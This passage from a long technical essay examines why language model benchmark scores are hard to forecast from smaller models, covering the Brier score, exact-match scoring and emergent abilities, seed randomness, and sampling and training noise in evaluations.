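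The rescaled probability has the same problem in a milder form. Its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, equal the log likelihood of the correct choice minus the log of the wrong choices' combined probability. So it also depends on a difference, but one that involves all the wrong choices rather than only the most likely one.

The model's answer can depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong choices. If the correct choice has 0.4 after rescaling, the model is right when three wrong choices have 0.2 each, but wrong when one of them has the whole 0.6. A value above 0.5 for the correct choice guarantees a right answer. With four choices, a value below 0.25 guarantees a wrong answer, because at least one wrong choice must then be above 0.25. The result is uncertain only between 0.25 and 0.5, where a model that has started to learn a subject will often be. Schaeffer and colleagues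 also conclude, from plots of two benchmarks, that a value above 0.5 guarantees a correct answer, but they are slightly too pessimistic in concluding that a value below 0.5 is a poor guide to accuracy.

Real models shift probability between wrong answers in this way. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) shows the rescaled probabilities that three Pythia models gave to the choices in individual MMLU questions. All Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so they differ only in size. One of the questions is about which structure is part of the small intestine.

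| Choice | 70 million parameters | 160 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ileum (correct) | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Sigmoid colon | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Cecum | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Ascending colon | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The smallest model scores three of the choices about equally, the middle-sized model picks the right answer, and the largest picks the sigmoid colon, which is wrong, by a small margin. The middle-sized model's highest-scoring wrong answer was the cecum, so a forecaster who tracked only the cecum would have missed the largest model's switch to the sigmoid colon.

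On another question, a student needs 80% on a test of 35 problems, and the task is to work out how many the student can miss. The answer is 7. The models with 70 million and 160 million parameters gave the highest probability to 8 (0.48 and 0.55, respectively). The 1-billion-parameter model gave the highest probability to 28, the number of problems the student must get right, and a probability of only 0.08 to 7.

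Wu and Lo chose these questions to illustrate scores that rise and then fall, or the reverse, so the examples don't show how common such shifts are. The models are also small, and the probabilities they assign to the answers may have little to do with the content of the question. The smallest model assigned exactly the same four probabilities to the answers for the algebra question as to those for an unrelated question about morals.

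### Why the Brier score doesn't repair the link

On ARC Challenge and most other benchmarks, replacing accuracy with the Brier score restored none of the lost correlation with compute. Accuracy depends only on which answer choice the model ranks highest, whereas the Brier score is continuous, which is why a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and two colleagues recommended it. Coarse scoring is therefore probably not the main problem, since the Brier score should then have restored most of the correlation.

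This is because the formula uses only rescaled probabilities, from which the raw probability of the correct choice can't be recovered. A rescaled value of 0.45 could come from a raw probability of 0.01 or of 0.0001. In the invented example, the Brier score got worse and then better along with the rescaled probability, although the raw probability rose throughout.

The Brier score also brings in some variation of its own. If the correct choice has a rescaled probability of $q$ and there are three wrong choices, the score can lie anywhere between

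$$\tfrac{4}{3}(1-q)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad 2(1-q)^2$$

depending on how the rest is divided. The lower end corresponds to an even split and the upper end to a single rival. At $q = 0.4$ the range is 0.48 to 0.72. The highest possible score is thus half as large again as the lowest, whereas accuracy at the same $q$ can be either 0 or 1. This fits what Schaeffer and colleagues saw in their plots, where the Brier score followed the rescaled probability more closely than accuracy did but still varied a good deal.

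Wu and Lo object to this dependence on the wrong choices because there is no obvious reason why one way of dividing probability among them should show more ability than another. Their alternative, the Target-Conditioned Brier score, combines all the wrong choices into one and scores each question as $-(1-q)^2$, where higher is better. Across 56 models, this score rose smoothly with compute on a set of questions in Persian, but on MMLU and an arithmetic test it still rose sharply after a long flat stretch. The score no longer depends on how probability is divided among the wrong choices, but $q$ still depends on their total probability.

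They then left out the rescaling and put the raw probability of the correct choice into the same formula. This removed the sharp rise on the arithmetic test and made the scores of larger models easier to forecast on both that test and the Persian questions, but it did not help on MMLU.

However, the version without rescaling was less closely correlated with accuracy on all three tests. The difference was small on MMLU, where the rank correlation was 0.87 compared with 0.91, but larger on the Persian questions. On the hardest questions, small models gave every choice a raw probability near zero, so the score was at its minimum and couldn't distinguish a model that was guessing from one that favored a wrong answer.

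Magnusson and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a different problem. They trained models on 25 collections of text and asked whether small models could predict which of two collections would produce the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model. They compared several measures:

- the raw probability of the correct choice
- the combined raw probability of all the choices
- the rescaled probability of the correct choice
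- the margin between the correct choice and its strongest rival
- accuracy itself

On five of their ten benchmarks, the two raw probabilities gave better predictions than the other measures when the models were small. Once compute was within a factor of ten of the target, accuracy and the measures that count wrong choices tended to overtake them, and the raw probabilities sometimes became less reliable as compute grew. Their task was to rank datasets, not to forecast a score, so it doesn't test the correlations directly. But it suggests that ignoring the wrong choices is most useful far from the target, and that a forecaster close to the target needs the information about wrong choices, even though it makes the score irregular.

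### Whether the fluctuations average out

Forecasts target a benchmark's average score over hundreds or thousands of questions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that random shifts in probability among wrong answers don't cancel out in this average. Accuracy is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, so a shift from one wrong choice to another may change whether the model answers correctly or may have no effect, depending on whether either was close in probability to the correct choice. The researchers suggest that this partly explains why benchmark averages have been hard to predict.

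The claim is too strong if taken literally. If such shifts turn forty of a larger model's answers from right to wrong and forty others from wrong to right, its accuracy is unchanged. When the shifts on different questions are independent, they will largely cancel over a long test, no matter how nonlinear the scoring of each question is.

Average accuracy depends on how widely the gap $\Delta$ varies between questions, as well as on its mean. Suppose the gaps follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5. The gap is positive on 69% of questions if the standard deviation is 1, and on 60% if it is 2. Two models with the same average gap can therefore differ by nine points of accuracy, so a forecaster can't determine the score from the average probability of the correct choice, or even from its average advantage over the incorrect choices.

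Movements that affect many questions at once don't cancel either, as the Modus Tollens task showed. A model of a certain size might similarly favour the last choice, or the most familiar phrase, across an entire benchmark. We can't tell from the published correlations how much of the movement is shared this way, because Schaeffer and colleagues calculated them separately for each question.

On most of the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined, scores did not follow a simple curve, even though each score was already an average over questions. Averaging over many tasks as well works better. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues found that average error across tasks falls smoothly as loss falls.

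### Forecasting the wrong choices

If wrong answers cause the problem, a forecaster could try to predict their probabilities too. Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a separate scaling law for each choice in each question, then extending all four curves to the planned model's compute to see which is highest. They were encouraged that the probabilities of correct and wrong choices are positively related, which suggests that wrong choices also follow some trend. They did not fit any such laws, and leave open how much these would improve a forecast.

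They acknowledge a serious difficulty, which is that the probability of the wrong choices varied over several orders of magnitude at any given probability of the correct one. Some of that spread probably comes from lasting differences between questions, such as answer length. A law fitted to a single question would account for that part, but the rest would remain as error.

When two curves are nearly parallel, a small error in either can greatly change where they are predicted to cross. In the earlier example, the gap between the correct choice and the incorrect one shifts by 0.2 in the correct choice's favor with each tenfold increase in compute. If the correct choice is currently 0.4 behind, it should catch up after two such increases, at 100 times the compute. An error of 0.1 in the current gap changes that compute estimate by a factor of about three. If the true shift is 0.1 instead of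 0.2, the crossing is at 10,000 times the compute. MMLU has 14,042 questions with four choices each, so fitting a law to every choice would require about 56,000 curves. Errors on individual questions could partly cancel in the total, but nobody has shown that they would.

Nobody appears to have published per-choice laws since. The nearest later work fits a curve to each question but ignores the individual wrong choices. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrow a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Schaeffer is one of the authors. In their version, the predicted probability of the correct choice for model $i$ on question $j$ is

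$$\sigma\big(d_j(\theta_i - z_j)\big), \qquad \theta_i = a \log C_i + b$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $z_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $d_j$ determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute $C_i$. The predicted benchmark score is the average over all the questions.

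The method needs few questions to evaluate a new model because it uses a single ability estimate per model across all questions. Truong and colleagues calibrated it on 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They report that, after calibration, 50 questions per benchmark are enough to estimate a new model's scaling, with decisions as good as or better than those from the traditional approach.

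But as long as $d_j$ is positive, the curve for each question can only rise with compute. For the invented question with rescaled probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.60, the method would fit a steady increase and treat the dip as noise. It therefore relies on such dips cancelling out across a benchmark, which the earlier paper doubted. Accurate predictions for whole benchmarks would be evidence that the dips cancel out, but they wouldn't help predict when a model will learn to answer a particular question.

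In the original study, the researchers acknowledge two further limits. They did no backtest, because they used the scores of every model in a series to calculate the correlations. They also write that a proper predictive method should identify well in advance the point at which accuracy starts to change.

The study also covers only multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood, and it cites other researchers' finding that these scores often disagree with the answers a model generates freely. If an evaluator samples answers from the model's own probabilities, the chance of a correct answer is the total probability of all the correct texts the model could write. That chance doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among wrong answers, so it resembles the raw probability near the start of the chain. If the model instead always writes the most probable next token, the probabilities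 of specific wrong alternatives matter again.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, 2025) addresses both limits by predicting the pass@k of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less. It compares three scaling laws, based on compute, on parameters and tokens, and on the log likelihood of a reference solution. All three predicted about equally well, even though the third uses only the probability of one correct answer and doesn't compare it with wrong answers. The compute law was slightly worse when $k$ was small, and the reference-solution law was slightly worse when $k$ was large.

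## All-or-nothing scoring and sudden jumps in ability

When a model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list, its score may not rise steadily with compute. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong token, so a model can keep failing even as it gets better at predicting nearly every token. In 2023, three Stanford researchers argued that many reported emergent abilities come from this kind of scoring. Later experiments found jumps that remain when the scoring changes.

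### How small gains per token become a jump

Suppose the correct answer is $L$ tokens long ($L$ stands for length here, not loss), and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is $p$ multiplied by itself $L$ times:

$$\text{score} \approx p^L$$

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

| Probability per token | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
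|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as $p$ rises, but the score barely rises at first. The slope of the score is $Lp^{L-1}$, so for $L = 30$, an extra percentage point of token accuracy raises the score by about 1.4 points at $p = 0.90$ and about 22 points at $p = 0.99$.

To connect this to model size, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), assume that the loss per token, $-\ln p$, follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

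$$-\ln p = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{score} \approx \exp\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is negative. Plotted against the logarithm of $N$, the score of a long answer stays close to zero and then climbs, although nothing abrupt happens to the loss.

The formula can be checked against GPT-3's three-digit addition, where the score rose from 8% to 80% between the two largest models. Since $-\ln(\text{score}) = L \times (-\ln p)$, comparing the two models cancels the length $L$, so $-\ln p$ must have fallen by a factor of about 11 for 14 times the compute. Reducible pretraining loss would fall by a factor of only about 1.6 over the same range, going by the compute-optimal exponent of 0.178. If each answer has three digits and each digit is a token, accuracy per digit rose from about 43% to 93%. All-or-nothing scoring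 therefore exaggerated the jump, but the model's arithmetic also improved far faster than its general ability to predict text.

### Where independence fails

Multiplying the token probabilities doesn't require them to be independent if each one is the probability of the right token given that all the earlier tokens were right. The inaccuracy comes from replacing them all with a single average $p$. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors are not independent and that the error rate varies between tokens, but they keep the approximation because its curves resemble the published ones.

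The approximation can be too high or too low. Suppose 29 of the 30 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the one hard token has a probability of 0.2. The average is 0.972 and the formula gives 43%, but the true score is 19%. If instead the model has $p = 1$ on every token in half the questions and $p = 0.8$ on every token in the rest, the average is 0.9 and the formula gives 4%, but the true score is about 50%.

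Mistakes can also cause further mistakes, because the model reads its own earlier output as it writes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple approximation, not fitted to any data, in which the failure probability at step $t$ is

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c_{\text{ctx}})^{t-1}$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the failure probability when every earlier step was correct, and $c_{\text{ctx}}$ is the influence of earlier errors. With invented values of $\bar{q} = 1\%$ and $c_{\text{ctx}} = 0.05$, the failure probability rises to about 4% by step 30 and averages 2.2% over the 30 steps. Using that average to set $p = 0.978$ in $p^L$ gives a predicted score of 51%. The true score is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, because a fully correct answer contains no earlier errors that could make later steps more likely to fail.

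*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment on this effect. The more errors the researchers inserted into the record of a model's earlier turns in a long task, the lower its accuracy was at turn 100. Larger models handled long contexts better in general but were no less prone to follow their own mistakes with more errors.

Models also sometimes recover from a mistake, and a wrong intermediate step doesn't necessarily lower a score that depends only on the final answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects on similar grounds to Yann LeCun's well-known argument that if every token has error probability $e$, the chance of a correct output of $n$ tokens decays as $(1-e)^n$. It argues that errors can't be independent, because sampling several answers and taking the most common one improves accuracy. This inference is weak, because independent errors would scatter over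 many different wrong answers and could easily leave the right one the most common.

### Changing the score and keeping the answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped suddenly as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. For an answer of $L$ tokens, each correct with probability $p$, the expected distance is roughly $L(1-p)$, which falls linearly as $p$ rises. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

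They also enlarged the test sets. A model that gets each of five digits right with probability 0.3 should get about 0.24% of whole answers right, and on a test of 100 questions it has a 78% chance of scoring zero. With more questions, every model in the family scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. So on these two tasks, the smaller models appeared unable to do arithmetic partly because the tests had too few questions.

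Four models are limited evidence that performance improves smoothly with size, especially since the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. The researchers also did not use the three smaller models to predict the largest model's performance. Partial credit may also reward models that have not learned to add, since a model that has learned only roughly how large a sum should be will often get the number of digits and the first digit right.

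Their second line of evidence is a survey of BIG-Bench. To find candidate jumps, they divided each curve's total change by its typical step from one model size to the next (the root of the median squared step). The result is low for a curve that rises evenly and very high for one that is nearly flat apart from a single jump. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any candidates. In Jason Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, over 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy.

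BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, and the jumps tend not to appear under metrics other than those two. This matters because the 92% would be less striking if the two metrics also scored most of the tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations, so a few curves will look like jumps by chance. Finally, they took tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice accuracy and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

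The third test deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. The researchers then counted only reconstructions whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the count rose sharply at a certain network size. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but appeared to jump when they had to get every image in a sequence right. These results show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but they can't show that any particular jump in a language model arose that way.

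Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than in the paper. He told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage of emergent abilities exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper says that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of those previously claimed appear to be mirages. Schaeffer and his coauthors also couldn't test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, because those models were private.

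### A floor that ends at a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for jumps in scores plotted against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens each. All the models used the same text sources, tokenizer and architecture.

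Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores on all twelve datasets. Scores rose from the start of training on eight of these, including HellaSwag. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. All three main models stayed at the floor on these four until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The 28 smaller models were still close to the floor on them when training ended.

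Du and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the turning point by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score. The turning point remained. The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but it never fell below 0.75, the score for spreading probability evenly over four choices. A model can improve this much without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it always answers "A" with full confidence, its Brier score is 1.5, and learning to spread its probability evenly halves that.

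Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result, in which four BIG-Bench tasks lost their jumps under the Brier score. They suspect that the published values had been divided by the number of choices. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two choices, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model beats those values. The smooth curves would then mostly show smaller models approaching the score for guessing, and the ability would still appear only at the largest size. The objection is serious, though it depends on their suspicion about how the values were calculated. Schaeffer's later work on correlations with compute also found that the Brier score helped little. Du and colleagues also reject the raw probability of the correct answer as a metric, because the wrong answers can become more probable along with it.

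The loss threshold also has limits as evidence. The researchers tried continuous metrics on only two of the four datasets, both multiple-choice exams, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. They couldn't look for the same threshold in public models because the largest Pythia model never scores above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released intermediate checkpoints of LLaMA. The agreement between the four thresholds is also less surprising because one dataset is a translation of another.

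Their curves bend at the threshold rather than leaping, so what they mainly establish is that the floor is real. If the threshold loss $\eta$ is known, it can be turned into a model size. With the amount of training text fixed, a model leaves the floor at about

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

parameters, where $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss and $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ come from the scaling law for loss. A forecaster whose models are all above the threshold can't learn $\eta$ from their scores, however, and has to take it from an earlier series of models trained on the same data.

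### Same size, different outcomes

Most scaling plots show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models at each size. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters.

In one task, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded and the average accuracy of the successful ones grew gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually see the most common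 result, and therefore a jump.

Averaging scores over seeds smooths the curve, but the average doesn't describe any actual model. If 30% of runs score 90% and the others score 5%, the average is about 30%, and no run scores close to that. A developer who can afford only one large run needs to forecast both the chance that the model learns the skill and its score if it does.

Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token in each answer, because one wrong token spoils a sum and an average over 40 digits would hide it. The results still fell into two groups, at high and low values. The split appeared suddenly, when models reached three layers (with width fixed) or two attention heads per layer (with depth fixed). Below these sizes no seed succeeded, and well above them many still failed. The minimum model size for a capability can therefore be much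 smaller than the size at which single runs seem to acquire it.

For a test closer to practice, they took Qwen2.5, a family of public models from Alibaba, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently at 10%.

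The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster ($p < 0.001$). The loss on the training text formed one smooth peak, so a developer could not have used it to tell which copies had failed. But the copies near 0% had failed to produce a valid multiple-choice answer at all, so the experiment is mostly about learning a format. Damaging and retraining a finished model is also a rough substitute for pretraining it 80 times, which would have cost far more.

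In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions. English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which works on simpler sentences. The training questions fitted both rules. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, the 80 models with three layers clustered around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger models applied one rule more consistently, though for some it was the wrong rule.

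A change in the share of training runs that succeed can look like inverse scaling. On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the networks got wider because the chance of success dipped, even though average accuracy among successful runs rose throughout. It is unknown whether this explains any of the U-shaped curves in large language models, since nobody has trained those models with hundreds of random seeds.

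*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar randomness in ordinary pretraining. At each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, it used ten Pythia models that differed only in random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some at smaller sizes never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds.

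The answer here is a single token, so $p^L$ can't explain the jump. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. At the same time, some of the model's attention heads, which link each token to earlier ones, switched from spreading their attention nearly evenly to a clear pattern, such as attending to the previous token. The researchers copied the new patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint from just before the jump, and this recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence of a real change inside the model.

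Still, Baherwani and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct token rather than its logarithm, and a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would be invisible on such a plot. They also tested one prompt at a time, partly because the ability to answer different prompts emerges at slightly different moments. A benchmark that averages over many prompts would smooth out some of the abruptness.

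### Which score the forecast is for

Emergent abilities are supposed to appear sharply and at a scale nobody could foresee, two properties that Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish. They showed that scoring can create the sharpness, and that it hid a good deal of GPT-3's progress in arithmetic before the apparent jump. Du, Zhao and Baherwani's groups showed that some floors and jumps remain when performance is measured continuously. These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks and models. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper on small-scale experiments also concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. No one has retested the whole list of reported emergent abilities, so the proportion that would disappear with better measurement is unknown.

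The unpredictability of these jumps is harder to explain away than their sharpness. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (Quanta Magazine, 2024) that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when. She said the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense.

The all-or-nothing score may also be the one people need. In the same article, Wei responds to the Stanford argument by saying that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Quanta Magazine gives the example of adding 100 and 278, where 376 is clearly closer than −9.34. A score that gives credit for being closer is better for tracking a model's progress. But 376 is no use to someone adding up an invoice, and a program that crashes on its last line is no use either. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept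 that the best metric depends on what people want, and that human judgments of quality might have thresholds of their own.

A forecaster can predict the smooth quantity and convert it into the all-or-nothing score, but the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose the forecaster predicts a token accuracy of 0.97, give or take 0.01, for a 30-token answer. Even if the formula $p^L$ held exactly, the predicted score could range from 29% to 55%.

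## Sampling error, training noise and the choice of test settings

A forecaster fits a curve to measured scores that would vary slightly if someone repeated the measurements, so the points scatter around even a smooth trend. This scatter has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

| Cause | What would change the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite questions | Different questions of the same kind | A longer test, or comparing models question by question |
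| Finite answers | Sampling the model's answers again | Several answers per question |
| Checkpoint | Saving the model a little earlier or later | Averaging several checkpoints |
| Training seed | Other starting parameters or another order of data | Training more than once |
| Prompt format | Other wording, examples or layout | One fixed format for every model |

### Finite questions and answers

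Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. Suppose a model would get a share $p$ of that larger set right, and the test has $n$ independent questions. The typical distance between the measured score and $p$, called the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p = 0.5$ with 1,000 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/1000} \approx 0.016$, or 1.6 percentage points, and about 95% of measured scores will fall within 3 points of the true one. On a 30-question exam, the standard error is 9.1 points, so a model whose true score is 50% could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

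The formula underestimates the error when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups can make standard errors more than three times as large. Even without grouping, small gaps between models are often within the error. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other are not statistically significant.

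If the model samples its answers at random, part of the error comes from the sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this part from the error due to the choice of questions. Let $p_j$ be the chance of a correct answer to question $j$, and let the model answer each question $k$ times. The variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_j) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_j(1-p_j)\big)}{k}\right]$$

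With one answer per question, the two terms add up to $p(1-p)/n$, so the simple formula already covers both. Taking more answers per question shrinks only the second term. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions of a 30-question exam and a 10% chance on the rest. Taking sixteen answers per question reduces the standard error from 9.1 percentage points to 7.4, and taking more cannot reduce it below 7.3.

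Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the error from the choice of questions. Suppose one model scores 52% and another 50% on 1,000 questions. If they took separate tests of that length, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points. If they took the same test, and only the first model was right on 60 questions and only the second on 40, it would be 1.0 point. Forecasting benefits in the same way, since the small models and the large one usually take the same test, so unusually hard questions lower the fitted curve as well as the large model's score.

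### How the error grows along an extrapolated curve

Errors that differ from model to model are more harmful because they tilt the curve. Suppose a forecaster has $m$ models with scores on a straight line in $x$, the logarithm of compute, and each score has an independent error of typical size $s$. The standard error of the fitted line at a new point $x_0$ is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

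where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $x_i$. The second term grows with distance from the middle of the data. The table applies the formula to five models spaced evenly between $10^{19}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP, all scoring close enough to 50% to have the errors calculated above.

| Extrapolation factor | Standard error, 1,000 questions | Standard error, 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 points | 12 points |
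| 100 | 3.1 points | 18 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 23 points |

These figures leave out the error in the large model's own measured score, and they hold only if the straight line is correct. A curved formula has more constants to estimate, and its error usually grows faster. Spreading the models over a wider range of compute reduces the error. If the same five models ran from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP, the error at $10^{23}$ would fall from 3.1 points to 2.1. However, very small models often score at the floor, and those scores can't be used to estimate the slope.

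### Noise from training

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to the test. They trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten differing only in their starting parameters and ten only in the order of the training data. Scores also varied within a single run, with accuracy on ARC Challenge spanning 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model.

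The benchmarks whose scores varied most between the last checkpoints also varied most between runs. Across benchmarks, the scatter among checkpoints had an $R^2$ of 0.82 with the scatter from starting parameters and 0.86 with the scatter from data order ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line in the other accounts for). A developer can therefore identify noisy benchmarks from a single training run. The two kinds of noise can still differ in size, though, and averaging checkpoints can't predict the score another seed would have produced. Magnusson and colleagues found that on most of their tasks, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some training data.

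Pretraining loss varies much less. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three separately drawn billion-token samples, with many passes over each sample. The standard deviation of the validation loss across the three runs was at most 0.003, on a loss of about 3.

A longer test doesn't necessarily remove training noise. Heineman and colleagues generated a benchmark of over 30,000 questions with AutoBencher, which has a strong language model write questions from Wikipedia articles. At that length the sampling error is below 0.3 points, but the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model's last checkpoints varied by about 0.7 points. Independent changes in the answers to different questions could not have produced variation above 0.3 points, so the answers to many questions must have shifted together. A sample of only 300 questions from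 ARC Easy, the easier part of ARC, was less noisy. On the six benchmarks they sampled this way, adding questions helped up to about 1,000, but adding more did little on some of them.

### Choosing training data with small runs

Noise matters less to a developer who only has to choose between two options than to one who has to predict a score. To test whether developers can use small models to pick the better of two text collections, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. They trained each model on 100 tokens per parameter.

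Ranking the collections by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models, which take about 2% of the large models' compute, gave the right answer for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The compute needed varied greatly between benchmarks. ARC Easy gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, whereas BoolQ did no better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter target models.

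They also tried eight kinds of scaling law, each fitted to several sizes of model and extended to the target. None gave better choices for the same compute than ranking models of a single size. Unlike such a ranking, a scaling law can predict that one collection will overtake another at a larger size, but it also adds extrapolation error, which may cancel out this advantage. The researchers saw many of the trends cross and found it hard to tell which crossings were real and which were noise.

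With raw probabilities as a proxy for accuracy, 0.01% of the target's compute was enough to rank over 80% of pairs correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. The small models rarely wrote a working program, so their accuracy on the programming tests was useless for ranking, but the probability they gave to a correct program still differed between collections. On two mathematics tests, the proxy ranked pairs no better than accuracy did, and both did about as well as chance.

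The largest of these models used about $7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, a small fraction of the compute used in a modern training run. The result also covers only one ratio of tokens to parameters.

### Signal, noise and their ratio

Two things decide whether a benchmark ranks small models usefully: how far apart it places them, and how much each score moves by chance. Heineman and colleagues define a measure of each. Signal is the largest gap between any two models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score:

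$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}$$

Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last $n$ checkpoints, also divided by the average. In models with 300 million parameters, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had nearly the same signal (0.056 and 0.054), but noise was 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and only 0.004 on MMLU. The signal-to-noise ratio was therefore more than twice as high on MMLU.

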